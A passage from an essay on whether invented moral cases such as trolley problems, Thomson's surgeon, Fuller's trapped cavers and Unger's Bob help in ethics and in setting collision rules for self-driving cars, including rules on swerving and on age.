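| Thomson's surgeon | Killing one person to save five is permissible | The surgeon may not operate |
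| The ticking bomb | Torture is always wrong in principle | The police may torture the bomber |
| Jim and the captives | Ethics is a simple calculation from the options available | It is hard to say what Jim should do |
| Bob's Bugatti | Nobody has a duty to make large sacrifices for strangers | Bob should have saved the child |

In the third case, by Bernard Williams, Pedro is about to have twenty innocent people killed, but offers to spare nineteen if Jim shoots the other one himself. Most readers don't find the decision easy even though the options and their results are clear, so ethics must involve more than adding up results.

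The fourth case is by Peter Unger. Bob has put his retirement savings into an expensive car and parked it just beyond a railway siding. A train is heading for a child trapped on the main line. Bob can divert the train into the siding, but it would then destroy his car, so he lets the child die. Nearly everyone finds his choice monstrous, including people who believed that no one could have a duty to give up a large part of their savings for a stranger.

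Stoner and Swartwood don't think it matters that few people will ever be in Bob's position. They compare his case to a trial of a cancer drug. The trial doesn't resemble a consultation between a doctor and a patient, but it would be absurd for the doctor to call it flawed for that reason, because it is meant to improve what she believes about the drug before she advises anyone. Likewise, Bob's case can change what people believe about charity before they plan their monthly budgets.

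This is a good answer to the complaint that trolley cases don't look like real decisions. But the doctor still has to ask whether her patient resembles the people in the trial, so external validity still matters when she applies the result. Bob faces a single choice in which he can be sure of saving one particular child. Someone planning a budget gives through an organisation, can't be sure of the result, and will face the same request next month. Bob's case refutes the belief that large sacrifices are never a duty, but it doesn't show how much of a salary to give away.

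Stoner and Swartwood defend high stakes in invented cases with a puzzle about probability. A game-show host hides a prize behind one of three doors, and you pick a door. The host, who knows where the prize is, opens one of the other two to show that it is empty, then lets you change your choice. Switching gives you a two-thirds chance of winning, but many people think it makes no difference. Suppose instead that there are a hundred doors and the host opens 98 empty ones after you pick. You should obviously switch, because your first guess had only a 1 per cent chance of being right and otherwise the prize is behind the one other closed door. The same reasoning applies to three doors.

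Extreme cases can clearly teach people something about ordinary ones. Anyone can prove that the reasoning in the puzzle is the same for three doors as for a hundred, but nobody can give a similar proof that the same moral principle applies to Bob and to a monthly donation. Keeling's comparison with ideal gases has the same problem.

Stoner and Swartwood also doubt that leaving characters anonymous does much harm. Readers who all pictured George Clooney as Thomson's surgeon would still judge that he may not kill the young man. The two philosophers rewrite the case with a surgeon called Sara, a divorced mother of two with student debts and a difficult relationship with her parents. The new version reads like a parody because these details don't bear on whether she may kill somebody for his organs.

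Stoner and Swartwood admit that missing details sometimes matter. When their students read each other's cases, they often fill the gaps with details from their own lives, which can reverse the judgment the author expected. Stoner and Swartwood take this as a sign that the author gave too little detail. Some driverless dilemmas probably have this fault. A reader who pictures a jaywalker fifty metres from a crossing may judge her more harshly than one who pictures a road with no crossing for two kilometres.

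Crain also worries that students and the public will get the wrong idea of ethics, for instance that it consists of rare emergencies. Stoner and Swartwood grant that explaining the method badly can do harm, but say this is a reason to teach it better. Teaching it better is easier in a classroom than on a website with millions of visitors, most of whom will never read an explanation.

Even these committed defenders of the method agree with the critics on the point that matters most for policy, which is that no one should derive a policy directly from an invented case. They call it a "gross abuse" of the ticking bomb story to argue from it that real governments should have torture available. People who argue this way treat the story as a model of a real decision, which it was never suited to be.

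### What a counterexample leaves open

In 2011, Adrian Walsh published what he called a moderate defence of thought experiments in applied ethics. He says that invented cases serve either as counterexamples or to show that a belief has absurd consequences (quoted in Stoner and Swartwood). But he criticises authors who make readers choose between the author's favoured answer and "some entirely unpalatable alternative" (quoted in Wright). A reader who picks the favoured answer may only be avoiding the other one.

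Brun adds another limit by separating a reader's judgment from the conclusion drawn from it. Suppose a reader judges that the tram driver may steer towards the one worker. To conclude that numbers matter, she has to assume that the number of workers is what makes steering permissible. Even then, her judgment only helps to refute the view that numbers never matter, and doesn't show that they always matter or that rights are unimportant.

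A conflict between a judgment and a principle also doesn't settle which one to give up. Brun assumes a method called reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and judgments until they fit together. Sometimes people should give up the judgment. For example, Brun cites research in which a victim's skin colour affected the answers of people strongly committed to ignoring it. They would be right to reject their own reaction and keep the principle.

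### Three lessons for vehicles

Lawlor lets readers assume that a bystander may divert the trolley, but still argues that cars should not swerve into people. He reaches this conclusion by comparing cases and asking what explains the difference between them.

In one of his cases, seven adults are waiting to cross a road. One runs across and gets safely past the middle. Five follow too late and are in the path of a car that can't stop in time. The seventh stays on the pavement. The car can brake and hit the five, swerve right into the first runner, or swerve left into the person on the pavement. Swerving on to the pavement seems a much worse way to save the five than swerving into the runner. But if a trolley could take any of three tracks, with five people on one and one person on each of the others, the two tracks with one person would seem equally good choices.

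Lawlor explains the difference by arguing that pavements are safe spaces, which cars must not enter if that would endanger anyone. He uses more cases to test another explanation, that the five brought the danger on themselves. In one, a freak wind blows two pedestrians into the road. They did nothing wrong, but he still thinks the car should keep off the pavement. In another, a motorcyclist jumps a red light with a passenger behind her, and a car can avoid them only by hitting a cyclist in a cycle lane. The passenger is innocent too, so blame can't determine whom the car should protect. Lawlor would protect the cyclist, because he is where he is supposed to be.

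Invented cases are useful here because each one rules out an explanation or makes it more precise. Lawlor also has practical reasons for his answer. Pedestrians who know that cars will keep off the pavement can protect themselves by staying on it, and the car doesn't have to work out who is to blame.

Lawlor's argument is weaker when he extends it to small risks. He imagines a car with five passengers facing a truck. If the car stays on course, there is a 90 per cent chance of a collision, which would give each passenger a 40 per cent chance of dying. If it swerves, a pedestrian on the pavement has a 1 per cent chance of dying. Lawlor says that the car should not swerve. The expected deaths are 1.8 for staying on course and 0.01 for swerving, so in 1,000 such emergencies about 1,800 passengers would die under his rule, while swerving would kill about ten pedestrians.

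Lawlor supports the rule with a version of the surgeon case. To save five patients, a doctor would have to perform a procedure on a healthy man that had a 1 per cent chance of killing him. Most people would agree that she may not do it without his consent. Lawlor acknowledges that this case differs from the car case, but says his opponents must show that the differences matter. Two of them seem to matter a great deal. The doctor has time to ask for consent, while there is no time to ask a pedestrian before a car swerves. Most pedestrians also travel by car at other times, and would be much safer overall if cars swerved in such emergencies. Fried's complaint that principles from trolley cases work badly for ordinary risks applies well to this argument.

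Some philosophers draw a more pessimistic lesson from trolley cases. In one of Thomson's cases, the only way to save the five is to push a heavy man off a footbridge into the trolley's path, and most people think this is wrong. But the psychologist Joshua Greene found that most people approve if a switch drops the man through a trapdoor instead. It is hard to see why this difference should matter morally. Shelley Kagan suspects that any principle that matched all our reactions to trolley cases would be full of such distinctions. If those reactions are that erratic, our reactions to driverless dilemmas are probably no more reliable. On this view, designers should rely on more general judgments, such as that fewer deaths are better than more, or that drivers shouldn't shift their risks on to cyclists.

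Greene's finding is a good reason to distrust a quick reaction to a single case. But the two general judgments just mentioned will sometimes conflict, and it is hard to decide which should take priority without imagining a situation where that happens. Cases can also show what a rule implies, however people feel about the result. In Goodall's motorcycle example, the rule implies that the car will hit the rider with the helmet. Whether that is unfair is still a moral judgment, but people can give reasons for that judgment and test them on other cases.

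Nyholm and Smids once argued that dilemmas involving driverless cars are less like trolley cases than many people assume. Nyholm now thinks comparing them is useful partly because of the differences. Anyone who lists those differences will notice what matters on the road, such as risk, legal responsibility and whether somebody caused the danger by driving recklessly. He recommends using trolley cases alongside other methods and doesn't think every researcher needs to work on them.

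That is sensible advice, but Nyholm also says the comparison is almost certain to be useful, which sets a very low standard. Comparing traffic with chess would also reveal important differences. A comparison has to teach people enough to justify the time they spend on it.

Nyholm also gives an example of how poorly people's survey answers can predict their reaction to a real policy. In 2016 a Mercedes representative, Christoph von Hugo, said at a Paris motor show that the company's self-driving cars would give priority to the people inside. He may have expected customers to approve, since surveys had found that people preferred to buy such cars. He withdrew the statement after an outcry. People who would choose a car that puts their own safety first can still object when a company promises the same priority to everyone else who buys one.

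### Questioning the story first

Law students and barristers learn not to "fight the hypothetical", meaning they should accept the facts in an invented case and answer the question. Wright thinks this is bad advice outside classrooms and courtrooms. He recommends looking for what is misleading in the story before looking for what we can learn from it.

His main example is a case the legal scholar Lon Fuller published in 1949. A landslide traps five cavers underground. They learn by radio that they will probably starve before rescuers reach them, and they ask whether they should draw lots and eat one of the group. No doctor, judge, official or priest will answer. On the twenty-third day they kill a man who had proposed throwing dice but then withdrew his consent. Rescuers reach the others nine days later, after ten workers have died trying to free them. The law requires the death penalty for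 anyone who wilfully kills, with no exceptions, and readers have to decide whether the survivors are guilty.

Wright asks why nobody drilled a narrow hole to send down food or water, and why the officials didn't at least warn the men that the law allowed no exceptions. He concludes that rescuers and officials may be able to prevent a tragic choice, and that the law should encourage them to try. He also argues that no court could properly judge the survivors, because law presupposes that people aren't in such desperate need. This second conclusion is much more doubtful, and it is itself a general claim based on an extreme case.

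Wright knows that questioning the facts can become a way of avoiding the problem, and he sees little value in asking whether the workers on the trolley track were wearing headphones. A useful test of such a question is whether its answer would change a real decision. In the tunnel case, it would help an engineer to ask why the car was going so fast towards a place where a rock hid the view, but not whether this particular child might jump clear.

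He also prefers experience to imagination because people can learn from the consequences of their mistakes, while nobody suffers the consequences of a wrong answer to a thought experiment. This argument is strong for common situations, such as approaching a crossing, but weaker for emergencies that have hardly ever happened. Engineers have to invent those emergencies too, but they can simulate them and measure what the car does.

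### Do not choose victims by age

The European and German rules forbid vehicles from considering people's age when somebody's life is at risk. Lawlor suggests examining this principle by comparing two cases that differ only in whether the person who will die is 20 or 80. He would not let cars discriminate by age, though he doesn't argue for that view in detail.

An invented case can test a reason for rejecting the principle. Some people would spare the young because the young have more years to live. Suppose a car must hit either one person of 30, who can expect another 50 years, or two people of 75, who can expect 12 years each. If the car followed a rule of saving the most years of life, it would kill two people to spare one. Anyone who objects to that must think that something besides years of life matters.

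If a hospital had one dose of a drug and two patients who needed it, aged 20 and 90, many people would give it to the younger one. That judgment counts against the belief that age can never matter, but it doesn't show that a self-driving car should consider age. The hospital has to choose a patient, whereas a car can brake in its lane without choosing anyone. Both patients are also already ill, while a car that swerves to spare a younger person may endanger someone who was safe.

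Invented cases can also show that the principle is ambiguous. Suppose a car must hit either a 20-year-old or a 70-year-old, whose chances of dying are 10 and 30 per cent, in line with Goodall's figures on age. In 100 such crashes, the results would be:

| Rule | 20-year-olds killed | 70-year-olds killed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose at random | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Hit the person more likely to survive | 10 | 0 | 10 |

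The second rule halves the deaths without giving anybody's life a lower value. But it always hits the younger person, and twice as many 20-year-olds die. An engineer could say that she used age only to predict injuries, and a young pedestrian could reply that the car had still hit him because of his age. Whoever writes the rule needs to say whether it forbids using age in this way. The case reveals this problem even if its invented percentages are inaccurate, but their accuracy would matter a great deal to anyone deciding how many deaths to accept for equal treatment.

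The principle also shouldn't stop a car from slowing down when it detects a child with a ball at the kerb. The car is responding to the child's age, but nobody becomes a victim as a result.

These cases help because people can examine the reasons behind each answer. Survey answers about age have much less internal validity, because they varied so much with the question asked that a designer couldn't tell whether people held a settled view.

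She would also need evidence that the car could judge pedestrians' ages accurately, which Lawlor and Hölzer both doubt. If they are right, a rule that favoured the young would often spare the wrong person. That is a practical reason to ignore age for now, but it would disappear if sensors improved, so a designer who thinks age discrimination is wrong should have a moral reason as well.

The designer would also have to test the perception software, which might still miss children more often than adults. If it missed 6 per cent of children and 5 per cent of adults, she would need about 8,000 images of each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. She would then have to check whether the missed detections made the car brake later, and whether engineers could correct the fault without making it worse at detecting adults.

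Older people would die more often than younger ones in similar collisions, even if the car detected everyone equally well. The designer would need injury data to estimate the difference, and records of where older people walk. She might then have the car pass a care home at 20 kilometres an hour instead of 30, which would more than halve the energy of any impact.
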